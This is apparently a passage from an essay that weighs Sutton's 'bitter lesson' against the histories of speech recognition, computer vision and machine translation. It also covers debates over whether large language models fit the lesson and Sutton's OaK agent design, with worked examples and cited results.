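According to Sutton, hidden Markov models won this competition. A hidden Markov model treats speech as sounds produced by a sequence of unobserved states. Each state has its own probabilities of producing different sounds, and the next state depends only on the current one.

Suppose a recogniser hears three short slices of sound, which it labels hissy, tonal, tonal, and has to decide between "so" and "us". The model for "so" has two states, S and O. It starts in S, and after each slice it stays there with probability 0.6 or moves to O with probability 0.4. Once in O, it remains there. S gives a hissy slice 90% of the time, and O gives a tonal slice 80% of the time. Three hidden paths could have produced the three slices:

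| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| S, S, S | 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.1) × (0.6 × 0.1) | 0.003 |
| S, S, O | 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.1) × (0.4 × 0.8) | 0.017 |
| S, O, O | 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.8) × (1 × 0.8) | 0.230 |

The total is about 0.25. A model for "us", with the vowel first and the hiss second, gives the same slices a probability of about 0.05. The sounds are therefore five times as probable under the model for "so".

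Adding up paths one by one soon becomes impossible, because five states and 100 slices give roughly 10⁷⁰ paths. Juang and Rabiner (1991), in *Hidden Markov Models for Speech Recognition*, explain that the program can instead store one running total per state at each slice and discard the histories, which cuts the work to about 5² × 100 = 2,500 steps. They also describe training, which starts from guessed probabilities, works out which states probably produced each slice of the training speech, re-estimates the probabilities from that, and repeats. No repetition makes the training speech less probable under the model.

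### Who won in 1976

Carnegie Mellon had a hidden Markov system in those years, James Baker's Dragon, but it did not win. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives Dragon's average sentence error rate as 51%, against 69% for Hearsay-I, the forerunner of Hearsay-II. But Dragon was five to ten times slower, because it searched every path.

Bruce Lowerre designed Harpy after studying what made those two systems work. According to his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), he kept Dragon's idea of a single network but removed the probabilities of moving from state to state, which are half of what defines a hidden Markov model. He wrote the word-boundary rules by hand and used partly automatic methods to learn pronunciations and sound templates from recordings. Harpy, which won the competition, therefore combined compiled linguistic knowledge with some learning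 and an efficient search.

In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Frederick Jelinek (2009), who had led IBM's speech research, calls Dragon clearly the best of the ARPA recognisers and Harpy the best of the rest. He was writing more than thirty years after the ARPA project, and the figures from the time do not support his ranking.

Sutton's summary is more accurate as a statement about architecture. Huang and his co-authors group Dragon and Harpy together because both use a single, fairly simple principle, finding the best overall match, and contrast them with Hearsay's community of specialists. Harpy beat Hearsay-II with a third of the computation. Erman and colleagues thought this was partly because Harpy's efficient network let it search more of the possibilities before it discarded any, but they also credited its better rules for word boundaries and more debugging. Reddy called the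 programme one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that knowledge is a hindrance.

Later developments in speech recognition supported Sutton's view. Erman and colleagues expected problems with Harpy's uniform network on tasks that needed more complex kinds of knowledge, though they noted that falling computer costs might make larger networks practical. Over the next two decades, researchers restored probabilities to the uniform network and extended it to much harder tasks, while the blackboard architecture disappeared from mainstream speech recognition.

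### IBM's statistical approach

IBM took up speech recognition in 1972. According to Jelinek, it did so because the company worried that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power.

Jelinek's group treated the speaker's words as a message sent through a noisy channel. Given sounds *A*, the recogniser chooses the word string *W* with the highest value of

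*P*(*A* | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

The first factor comes from hidden Markov models and the second from a model of which word strings are likely. In the example above, "so" scored higher than "us" on sound alone, 0.25 to 0.05. But after the words "give it to", "us" might have a probability of 0.1 and "so" only 0.005. Multiplying the two factors gives about 0.001 for "so" and 0.005 for "us", so the recognizer chooses "us".

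The group estimated *P*(*W*) by counting word sequences. If "it to" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of office letters and "us" follows it 100 times, the estimated probability of "us" after "it to" is 0.1. Many valid three-word sequences never occur in the collection, so the program blended these counts with those for pairs and single words. This is a crude theory of English. A linguist on the team had promised to "just make a little grammar" instead but never produced one.

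The IBM researchers were "sure", in Jelinek's word, that a proper grammatical model would do better, and they commissioned a large collection of hand-parsed sentences to learn one from. They hoped that knowing the parts of speech of the preceding words would improve prediction, but it didn't. More elaborate models based on decision trees helped a little, but Jelinek judged that the gain did not justify the complication once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text. His first-hand account agrees with Sutton's, even though the IBM researchers had hoped for the opposite result.

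*Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) reports that IBM's system got more than 94% of words right with a 5,000-word vocabulary, as long as the speaker paused between words. *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1988) describes a version with a 20,000-word vocabulary that needed about 20 minutes of speech from each new user. By 1991, according to Juang and Rabiner, several systems had reached 96% word accuracy on continuous speech from unfamiliar speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and some grammatical constraints.

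These statistical systems still relied on much human knowledge. Engineers used a dictionary that spelled words using a set of about 50 phones, the basic sounds of speech. People chose the phones, and the systems learned from data how each one sounded. IBM's researchers refined this by modelling each phone together with its two neighbours, since the "b" in "table" differs from the "b" in "rob". Modelling every combination separately would have required 50³ = 125,000 models, so they used a statistical procedure to merge those that sounded alike.

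### Deep networks and end-to-end systems

Deep neural networks entered speech recognition around 2010 as a replacement for one component of existing systems. In those systems, a mixture of bell curves estimated how likely each hidden Markov state was to produce a given sound. Researchers in Toronto and at Microsoft replaced the mixture with a deep network and kept the rest. Huang and colleagues point out that the network's output categories were the hidden Markov states from earlier systems. The front end became simpler, however. Engineers had spent decades processing spectrograms (charts of loudness at each frequency over time) into compact features that suited the bell curves, but deep networks worked better with something closer to the raw spectrogram.

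The gains were large on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. The usual measure is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. In 2011 a Microsoft team reduced it from 23.6% to 16.1% on one standard Switchboard test, training both systems on the same 309 hours of speech. The older method needed 2,000 hours to reach 17.1%. By 2016 Microsoft had reached 5.8% on that test, level with the 5.9% it measured for professional transcribers, even though its system still contained hidden Markov states and a pronunciation dictionary.

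End-to-end speech recognition systems replaced the phones, dictionary and hidden states of hybrid systems with a single network that turns sound into letters or fragments of words. At first they were less accurate. In 2019 researchers at RWTH Aachen University compared the two designs on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and the hybrid made 15% fewer errors on the clean recordings and 40% fewer on the difficult ones. Its advantage grew when they cut the training data to 100 hours. Hand-built structure helped most when data was scarce, as Sutton's account would predict.

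More training data made speech recognition more accurate across different test sets. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. One version had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech without training on LibriSpeech. This matched wav2vec 2.0, a strong network from Facebook that had trained on it. But across 13 other test sets, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 29.3%. In 2025, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, which connects a speech network to a language model, reached 1.6% on clean LibriSpeech.

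Speech recognition has discarded most of what Newell's group wanted to build in, although this took about forty years. Systems kept using phones, the individual sounds of speech, for decades after they dropped grammars. Whisper still receives sound split into 80 frequency bands that are narrower at low pitches, roughly as in human hearing. Wav2vec 2.0 learns this step from the raw wave, so the bands are convenient but not necessary. Canary-Qwen's speech network also contains convolutions, which assume that neighbouring moments of sound are related.

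### Edges, cylinders and SIFT

Sutton mentions three discarded ideas in vision: edges, generalized cylinders and SIFT features. Each was a sensible response to the difficulty that the same object produces very different pixels when the light, distance or angle changes.

An edge is a place where brightness changes sharply. If a row of pixels reads 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80, the differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 70, 0, 0, and the 70 marks the edge. Doubling the lighting doubles the numbers but does not move the edge. People also recognise objects easily from line drawings, and neurophysiologists had found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges. But shadows and wallpaper patterns also produce edges, and an object that matches its background, such as a grey cat on a grey sofa, may produce hardly any.

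In 1971 Thomas Binford proposed that a program represent a part of an object as a generalized cylinder, which is defined by an axis and a cross-section that moves along it and may change size. A vase is a circle that widens and narrows as it moves up a straight line, and an arm is two such parts with a joint. A few numbers describe the object from every viewpoint. This representation is a very pure form of elegance of content, and it worked for aeroplanes. Around 1980 ACRONYM, a program by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, used it to pick them out in aerial photographs. It offers little help with a bush or a crumpled shirt, and recovering the axes from a cluttered photograph proved very hard.

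SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe introduced in 1999, describes small patches of an image instead of whole objects. The program finds distinctive spots by blurring the image to different degrees and looking for points that stand out at some level of blur, which gives the size of the spot. It then finds the main direction of brightness change there and measures everything else relative to that direction, so rotating the image doesn't affect the result. Finally, it divides the surrounding patch into 4 × 4 cells and records how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Two photographs of the same church taken from different distances produce many nearly identical lists of numbers, which a program can match.

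### AlexNet

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, gave computer vision methods a common test. In its annual competition, systems learned from 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, then had five guesses at the category of each new image. The winners in 2010 and 2011 applied elaborate statistics to hand-designed features such as SIFT, and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. The best entry of that kind in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%. Progress with this approach seems to have levelled off, though three years is a short period.

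AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained its 60 million parameters for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) describe the result as a pivotal moment that depended on ImageNet's size, better network designs, graphics processors and earlier research. By 2015 a much deeper convolutional network had reduced the error rate to 3.6%.

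Many filters in AlexNet's first layer became edge detectors during training, although nobody had programmed them to, and others came to respond to patches of colour. Early vision researchers had been right that edges are useful. Their mistake was to specify by hand how to use them, and the network's later layers learned better ways. As a reader commented on *A Better Lesson*, Brooks's reply to Sutton, good built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

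### Convolution and vision transformers

Brooks takes convolution's reuse of one filter across the whole picture as proof that people still design the front end of these networks. The filter's small size builds in a second assumption, that nearby pixels are related. With 3 × 3 filters, a unit in the first layer draws on an area 3 pixels wide, one in the second layer 5, and one in the tenth 21. The network can combine information from opposite corners of a photograph only in late layers, unless it shrinks the image along the way, as most networks do.

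The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, drops most of the image-specific structure built into convolutional networks. It cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. The network has to learn which patches are neighbours. Some structure remains, since the network applies the same weights to every patch and people chose to cut the picture into squares.

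The transformer needed a great deal of data to make up for its lack of built-in assumptions about images. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. With 14 million images, it was about as accurate. With Google's private set of 303 million, it scored 88.6% on ImageNet against 87.5% for the convolutional network, and took about a quarter of the computation to train.

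These figures somewhat overstate how much data transformers need. Within months, researchers at Facebook trained a transformer on ImageNet alone to 81.8% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for Google's transformer of similar size. They did it largely by cropping, distorting and blending the training images. These techniques also use human knowledge, for instance that a cropped picture of a cat still shows a cat, but they add it to the training data instead of the network.

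In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images and reached 90.4% on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers achieve with similar amounts of computation. This fits poorly with Sutton's third premise, that built-in knowledge levels off and then obstructs, because the built-in assumption of convolution helped when data was scarce and did no measurable harm when it was plentiful. But the amount of computation mattered more than the choice between the two designs, which supports his main claim.

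### Twenty years of CVPR papers

Yousefi and Collins tried to measure whether vision researchers as a group had learned the lesson. They randomly sampled 200 papers a year (171 in 2024) from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five scales: learning over engineering, search over heuristics, scalability with computation, generality over specificity, and fundamental principles over imitation of human cognition.

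Scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search did not. Papers with higher total scores also tended to attract more citations. The link was strongest in 2015, when the total score accounted for 17% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), but in 2021 it accounted for almost none.

The study is better evidence about what researchers wrote than about what worked. It had no human raters to check the models against. Agreement among the three models, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.57 and 0.69 on four of the scales but only 0.18 on fundamental principles, the scale nearest to elegance. The instructions gave "deep learning" and "neural networks" as examples of learning, so scores for learning would have risen as those words spread through abstracts, regardless of what the papers did. Citations measure popularity,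 and Yousefi and Collins counted them in July 2024, when the newest papers were about a month old.

### How leading vision models are trained now

In August 2025 Meta released DINOv3, a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Roughly, training adjusts the model until it describes different crops of the same picture consistently. *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of 26,104 abstracts from three major conferences, finds that research has consolidated around large pre-trained models, mostly built on vision transformers. *Position* (2026) scanned all 17,435 CVPR papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that a few families of pre-trained models account for much of the reliance on such models. It warns that many methods with "unsupervised" in their titles inherit the choices people made in assembling those models' training images.

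SIFT lasted longest in three-dimensional reconstruction. COLMAP, a standard program for working out where photographs were taken, still uses it by default, so Sutton was too quick to write in 2019 that "all this is discarded". A learned rival, VGGT, has since appeared. It is a transformer that estimates camera positions and depth directly from the pictures, with very little geometry in its design. The IEEE Computer Society includes it in its list of *CVPR Paper Awards* for 2025.

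Geometry still enters VGGT through its training, because people chose to have it predict camera positions and depth. Whether that counts as built-in knowledge is now in dispute. Sutton put space first on his list of things that designers should not build in, and the vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann has argued that three-dimensional representations are hand-crafted and will be abandoned like the others. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) replies that depth, unlike a grammar, is a physical quantity that instruments can measure. It adds that VGGT and a similar system needed only 8 to 20 million pairs of images and 3D measurements, while image generators train on billions of pictures. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the tasks differ and both 3D systems had already been trained on ordinary images.

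## Language, and whether language models fit the lesson

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language had been a holdout for symbolic methods and that he was surprised when neural networks became fluent in it. Researchers had taken linguistic rules out of their programs but fed in more and more text written by people, so those who accept the bitter lesson can still disagree about whether large language models (LLMs) confirm it.

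### From grammars to language models

A hand-written grammar has trouble with ordinary text because it permits too many readings. In "I saw the man with the telescope", either person may have the telescope, and a long newspaper sentence can have thousands of grammatical readings. Magerman concluded in *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing* (1995) that, for most interesting subjects, grammars were too complex and detailed to write by hand. His parser, SPATTER, learned from sentences that linguists had already analysed. It used the answers to a series of questions about each word and its neighbours to pick the most likely reading.

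SPATTER did significantly better than a parser with a hand-written grammar on IBM's computer manuals. On *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to 40 words, 86% of the phrases it marked matched those marked by linguists, and it found 86% of the phrases the linguists had marked. SPATTER learned how to parse instead of following a grammarian's rules, but it still used the linguists' idea of what a phrase is.

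Machine translation also began with rules. Systran, a widely used program, looked words up in a dictionary, worked out their grammatical roles and rearranged them, so that "red car" became "voiture rouge". The European Commission worked on the system for at least 16 years (Pigott, 1993, *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*).

IBM's Candide, from around 1990, used the noisy-channel method that IBM had developed for speech recognition. To translate a French sentence *F*, it looked for the English sentence *E* that maximized *P*(*F* | *E*) × *P*(*E*). It learned *P*(*F* | *E*) from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

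A small example shows how a program can learn a dictionary this way. Suppose it has only two pairs of phrases, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". It first splits each French word equally between the two English words in its pair. "The" is then assigned half of "la" from each pair, half of "maison" and half of "fleur". So "la" makes up 50% of the French assigned to "the", and "maison" makes up 25%. But "maison" makes up 50% of the French assigned to "house". In the next round, the program therefore assigns two thirds of "maison" to "house" and one third to "the". After further rounds, it matches "la" with "the" and "maison" with "house".

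The statistical method did not win at once. In a 1993 evaluation for ARPA, judges scored translations from French on two scales from 0 to 1. Candide's English was more fluent than Systran's, 0.58 to 0.54, but Systran conveyed more of the meaning, 0.74 to 0.67. Candide's builders had also reintroduced some linguistics by adding a grammar that captured relations between distant words.

By 2006, statistical translation systems did better than rule-based ones on text similar to their training data. In a comparison of French-to-English systems on European parliamentary proceedings, a statistical system from Montreal scored 30.4 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Systran, a rule-based system, scored 21.4. But on text from outside the parliament, human judges found no clear difference in quality between Systran and the best statistical systems. Hand-written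 rules held up better on unfamiliar material, a strength that Sutton doesn't mention in his account.

Neural translation replaced the separate parts of a statistical system with one network. The network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers and writes the translation piece by piece, and gradient descent adjusts all its parameters together. In 2016 Google asked people to rate English-to-French translations on a scale from 0 to 6. Its older statistical system averaged 4.93, its neural system 5.30 and human translators 5.50, so the neural system closed about two thirds of the gap to human translators.

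General language models then overtook specialised translation networks. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained to predict mostly English text and was not trained separately for translation. When its prompt included a few examples, it scored 39.2 on BLEU from French into English, compared with 35.0 for the best specialised system. From English into French, it scored only 32.6, compared with 45.6. In a yearly translation contest in 2024, Anthropic's general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group for nine of the 11 language pairs.

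This history supports Sutton's main claim about method, since each new approach to language used more computation and fewer linguistic rules. But each also needed far more human examples than the one before, unlike in Go, where AlphaGo's successor did better without them.

### Sutton's objections to language models

Many researchers regard LLMs as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson so far. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI in its early years, reports in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that Sutton's essay has become something like a biblical text among people who build leading LLMs. They ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it improves automatically with more computation. LLMs seem to pass that test easily, because their errors fall predictably as compute grows. The introduction to *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, with the pseudonymous writer and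 early scaling advocate Gwern Branwen, describes scaling as "the triumph of compute over elegance".

In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs were at best a mixed example of the bitter lesson. He objects to what the models learn from, what they learn about, and when they stop learning.

Sutton's objection to the data follows from his essay. The internet is finite, and the text on it is human knowledge. Adding more text makes the models better, which feels good to their builders, just as adding chess knowledge once did. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs because they can keep collecting data. He told Patel this would be "another instance of the bitter lesson".

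Sutton also denies that predicting text amounts to understanding the world. A world model predicts what will happen if the agent does something, whereas he thinks an LLM predicts what a person would say. He argues that text prediction has no goal, because guessing the next word does not change anything outside the model, and that without a goal no answer is right or wrong. If so, an LLM cannot supply prior knowledge for later learning, since prior knowledge is an early guess at a truth the learner can check.

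The objection that LLMs stop learning after release is the least disputed. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after release, however many people use it. Patel replied that LLMs do learn within a conversation, for instance by noticing a mistake in a calculation and trying another approach. Sutton does not count that as learning, because nothing in the network changes.

Patel later gave Karpathy figures that show how different the two processes are. He used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, which learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so its weights can hold only about 0.07 bits per token. During a conversation, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago and the conversation to working memory. The weights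 take in nothing new after training, which is a real limitation, and Patel and Karpathy both accept that LLMs lack continual learning.

Some companies update a model's weights after release. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton's collaborator Javed mentioned the coding tool Cursor, whose autocomplete model learns from its users. But Cursor pools data from thousands of people for each update. If the network learned from one person's corrections as they came in, it would damage what it had already learned.

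### Synthetic data and the big world

Sutton calls it "a big mistake" for LLM developers to address the shortage of human text by having computers generate more. His reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. Any program that generates data therefore describes a much smaller world than the real one.

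Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation. To train it on synthetic data, engineers would first have to work out how echoes behave in the places where it will fly. The drone could instead learn this from its own flights. His interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that self-driving car companies have trained successfully in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they found that real roads were different. He accepts that an agent should practise in simulation, provided it builds the simulator itself and corrects it from experience.

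The argument is strong for friction, weather and other people's intentions, but much weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate a problem and check the answer without modelling the physical world. Sutton recognised this difference in his interview with Patel, calling mathematics more like standard planning and saying that "the empirical world has to be learned".

### Patel's reply

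Patel (2025) reconsidered the interview a few days after publishing it. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he argues that Sutton draws too sharp a line between imitation and learning from experience. He borrows a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who likened human text to fossil fuel. Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. Human text may likewise be a temporary source that AI developers still need.

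Patel cites the precedent of AlphaGo, which learned from human games and was already superhuman, although AlphaZero was stronger without them. Training on human data therefore did not prevent superhuman play, even though it was not the best starting point. In their interview, Sutton conceded the principle but returned to his essay's point that researchers become attached to the knowledge they start with. Such attachment is not a technical reason why a model trained on text could not go on to learn from experience.

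Patel also argues that imitation is itself a very short form of reinforcement learning. Each episode lasts one token, and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. The mathematics partly supports this. Suppose a model gives probability *p* to the token that the writer actually used, and receives a reward of 1 if it picks that token and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is *p*. For any parameter *w*, the slope of that reward is

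d*p*/d*w* = *p* · d(log *p*)/d*w*

Ordinary text training follows d(log *p*)/d*w*, so for this token both methods push the parameter in the same direction. But when *p* is 0.01, imitation pushes 100 times harder, which helps explain why it is a fast way to begin.

But the formula leaves out the feature Sutton cares about most, which is learning from the consequences of one's own choices. During text training, the next token in the document is the same whatever the model predicts, so the data never shows where the model's own choice would have led. A chess program trained only to predict grandmasters' moves would have the same problem, because its training would not include opponents' responses to its mistakes.

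Patel's best argument is that training on text makes later learning from experience possible. Developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models trained on text to solve Olympiad problems and write working applications. Nobody knew how to train a model to do this from scratch. If the only feedback is whether a long attempt succeeded, each attempt gives at most one bit of information on average. A model that succeeds half the time gets the full bit, one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets about 0.01 bits, and one that never succeeds gets nothing.

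At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), that the project had come far too early. Developers now build such agents on language models, and the agents work much better. This counts against Sutton's claim that LLMs are the wrong starting point, at least for tasks on a computer.

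Patel expects LLMs to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across the board, before Sutton's approach does, but he thinks the systems that come after will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. Patel (2025) is more critical of the LLM approach in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort would be pointless if developers were really close to a system that learns the way people do.

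### Karpathy's reply, and how animals learn

Sutton supports his view with examples from infants and animals. In a June 2025 lecture reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he showed a video of an infant crawling around a play area and examining toys. No one gives the infant examples of which muscles to move. Even a pupil told that the capital of France is Paris has to discover how to say "Paris" with their own mouth. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would bring researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "just a small veneer on the surface".

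Karpathy agrees that animals do not learn by copying correct outputs, but he denies that they start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, which it could not do if it began by moving its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learner would. Evolution has already supplied much of the ability, and Karpathy thinks that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet. He calls this training "our crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a point from which reinforcement learning can work.

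Patel questioned this analogy when he interviewed Karpathy. He put the human genome at about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, and argued that evolution must therefore mainly supply a way of learning, whereas text training supplies a mass of facts. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks text training does two separate things, filling a network with knowledge and teaching it general ways of solving problems. The knowledge may even hold the network back by making it rely too heavily on memorized facts. He would like researchers to remove most of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core".

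That puts him closer to Sutton than his reply suggests. Both want a system that learns well and contains few human facts, and they disagree mainly about how to build one. The zebra shows that a capable animal need not begin as a blank slate, but it does not show that human text is a good substitute for evolution, which produced intelligence without starting from a finished example.

Karpathy also doubts that AlphaZero's success will carry over, because he sees Go as a simple, closed game, a harder version of noughts and crosses. He grants that LLMs are not pure examples of the lesson, since people write the text, select the examples for later training and tune the mix of practice tasks. He says developers are summoning "ghosts", imperfect replicas of the people whose documents the models copy, rather than building animals. He still believes the lesson is correct as an ideal to aim for, though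 developers may never fully reach it.

### Can a generative model discover anything?

Sutton made a more specific claim about generative AI in a June 2026 speech, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, meaning that a system has to produce different options, test them and keep the ones that work. A model that has only learned to resemble its examples can produce variations, but it cannot tell which of them are good. Its good outputs mostly come from its examples.

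He limited this claim to models that do not evaluate their own output while running. He said that some systems were capable of true discovery, including AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, the mathematics program AlphaProof, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The results of each can be judged by a standard other than imitation, such as whether a Go move improves the chance of winning or whether code passes its tests.

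That autumn, AI systems proved new mathematical results. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Andreas Maier describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI on 24 November, that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer. The exponent was formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Decades of earlier work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, so a model that merely repeated expert opinion would have got it wrong. In October, OpenAI had released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems and is covered in Dan Kagan-Kans's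 *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) and a Yam News report on the prize problems. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

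These proofs refute the idea that systems which start from human text can only repeat it, but they don't refute what Sutton said in June. As Karpathy noted, the leading laboratories now routinely follow text training with reinforcement learning, and in mathematics a computer can check a proof step by step. Both the reinforcement learning and the proof checking supply the evaluation that Sutton says imitation alone lacks. To test his claim about supervised learning, researchers would have to see whether a model that had learned only from examples, with no checker at any stage, could pick out its own good ideas.

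The June claim is hard to refute partly because it is narrow. Any system that makes discoveries reliably must select good results somehow, and Sutton can always attribute the discoveries to that selection. His 2025 claim that LLMs are the wrong starting point was bolder, and the recent results are evidence against it in mathematics. It is still unclear whether the same approach works where results can't be checked quickly, as in running a business or caring for a patient.

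By 2026, Sutton's side had softened that claim. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could train on as much text as they liked, and that he objected mainly to models not learning afterwards. But he doubts that anyone could simply add continual learning to an existing LLM. In his plan, a network learns how to learn while it acquires its first knowledge, so developers would have to train a new one from scratch.

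### OaK and Oak Lab

Sutton's alternative is OaK, short for "options and knowledge", a design for an agent that learns everything from experience. He presented it in August 2025 at a conference in Edmonton. It builds on a standard reinforcement-learning agent, which he described to Patel as having four parts:

- The policy chooses what to do in the current situation.
- The value function estimates how well things are going in the long run.
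- Perception turns raw sensations into a summary of the situation.
- The transition model predicts what each action will lead to.

The value function lets the agent learn before the final result arrives. If a chess player's estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% after taking a piece, the increase rewards the move immediately. Sutton's answer to the worry that rewards carry too little information is that the transition model learns from everything the agent observes.

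According to the abstract in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), OaK adds three features to this: all its parts learn continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps building more abstract ideas in five steps. The abstract for a later talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, names the steps, and the table illustrates them with a household robot.

| Step | What the agent does | Example |
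|---|---|---|
| Feature construction | Finds a new way to describe its situation | "In a doorway" |
| Subtask | Sets itself the goal of making that description true | Get to a doorway |
| Option | Learns how to do it and when to stop | Follow the wall until it ends |
| Model | Learns where the option leads and what it costs | About ten steps, works nine times in ten |
| Planning | Compares options by their predicted results | Doorway or window? |

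Planning with options takes much less computation. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step, being in a doorway is worth 50 points and getting stuck is worth nothing. The doorway option is then worth −10 + 0.9 × 50 = 35. If the window option takes four steps, always works and leads to a state worth 30, its value is −4 + 30 = 26, so the robot should head for the doorway. The robot only has to compare these two numbers, whereas planning ten single steps ahead, with four possible moves at each step, would mean considering about a million sequences. Once it has learned to reach doorways, it can use them to build larger ideas, such as "in the next room".

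No one has yet made OaK work as a whole. The Decoder reports that Sutton considers it out of reach until deep networks can reliably keep learning. One piece of his solution is continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. Ordinary networks start with random weights and gradually lose that variety. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and training then shows which are useful.

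In July 2026, Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to pursue these ideas. Their first research post introduced NetworkIDBD, an algorithm that learns how much credit to give each weight for a prediction. The Next Web reports that in their tests, it found the real pattern in data too noisy for the standard training rule. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware, because storing that many parameters would probably use more than 20 watts by itself. Sutton estimates that if a 2,000-watt version is possible today, a hundredfold improvement would bring it down to 20 watts in about ten years. Like his essay, this estimate relies on the falling cost of computation.

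Like Oak Lab, Ineffable Intelligence is betting on learning from experience. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, founded the company in London to build what its partner NVIDIA calls "superlearners".

### Is OaK elegant in method or in content?

OaK is partly a return to the kind of design that the bitter lesson seems to warn against. Sutton divides the mind into named parts with clear jobs, and elegance of content includes neatness in how a system divides into parts. An LLM has far less of this neatness, because nobody assigns one section of a transformer to planning and another to judging how well things are going. LLMs therefore follow Sutton's advice more closely than OaK does in their architecture, but less closely in their data.

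Sutton would defend OaK's parts as "meta-methods", which start without knowledge of the world. He does not tell the agent that the world contains doorways, or even objects or space. He told Sequoia Capital that no one can say what the right abstractions are, since they depend on the agent's world. Hearsay-II, a speech system from the 1970s, was also neatly divided into parts, but its designers filled them with knowledge about syllables, words and grammar.

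This defence works for what the agent knows, but less well for how it comes to know it. The five steps contain a substantive theory that an agent builds useful abstractions by picking out a feature, practising how to bring it about and then predicting the result. The theory may be right, but it is still one researcher's idea of how thinking works, and a large enough network might learn to plan some other way. OaK is therefore elegant in method and, in its overall plan, also in content.

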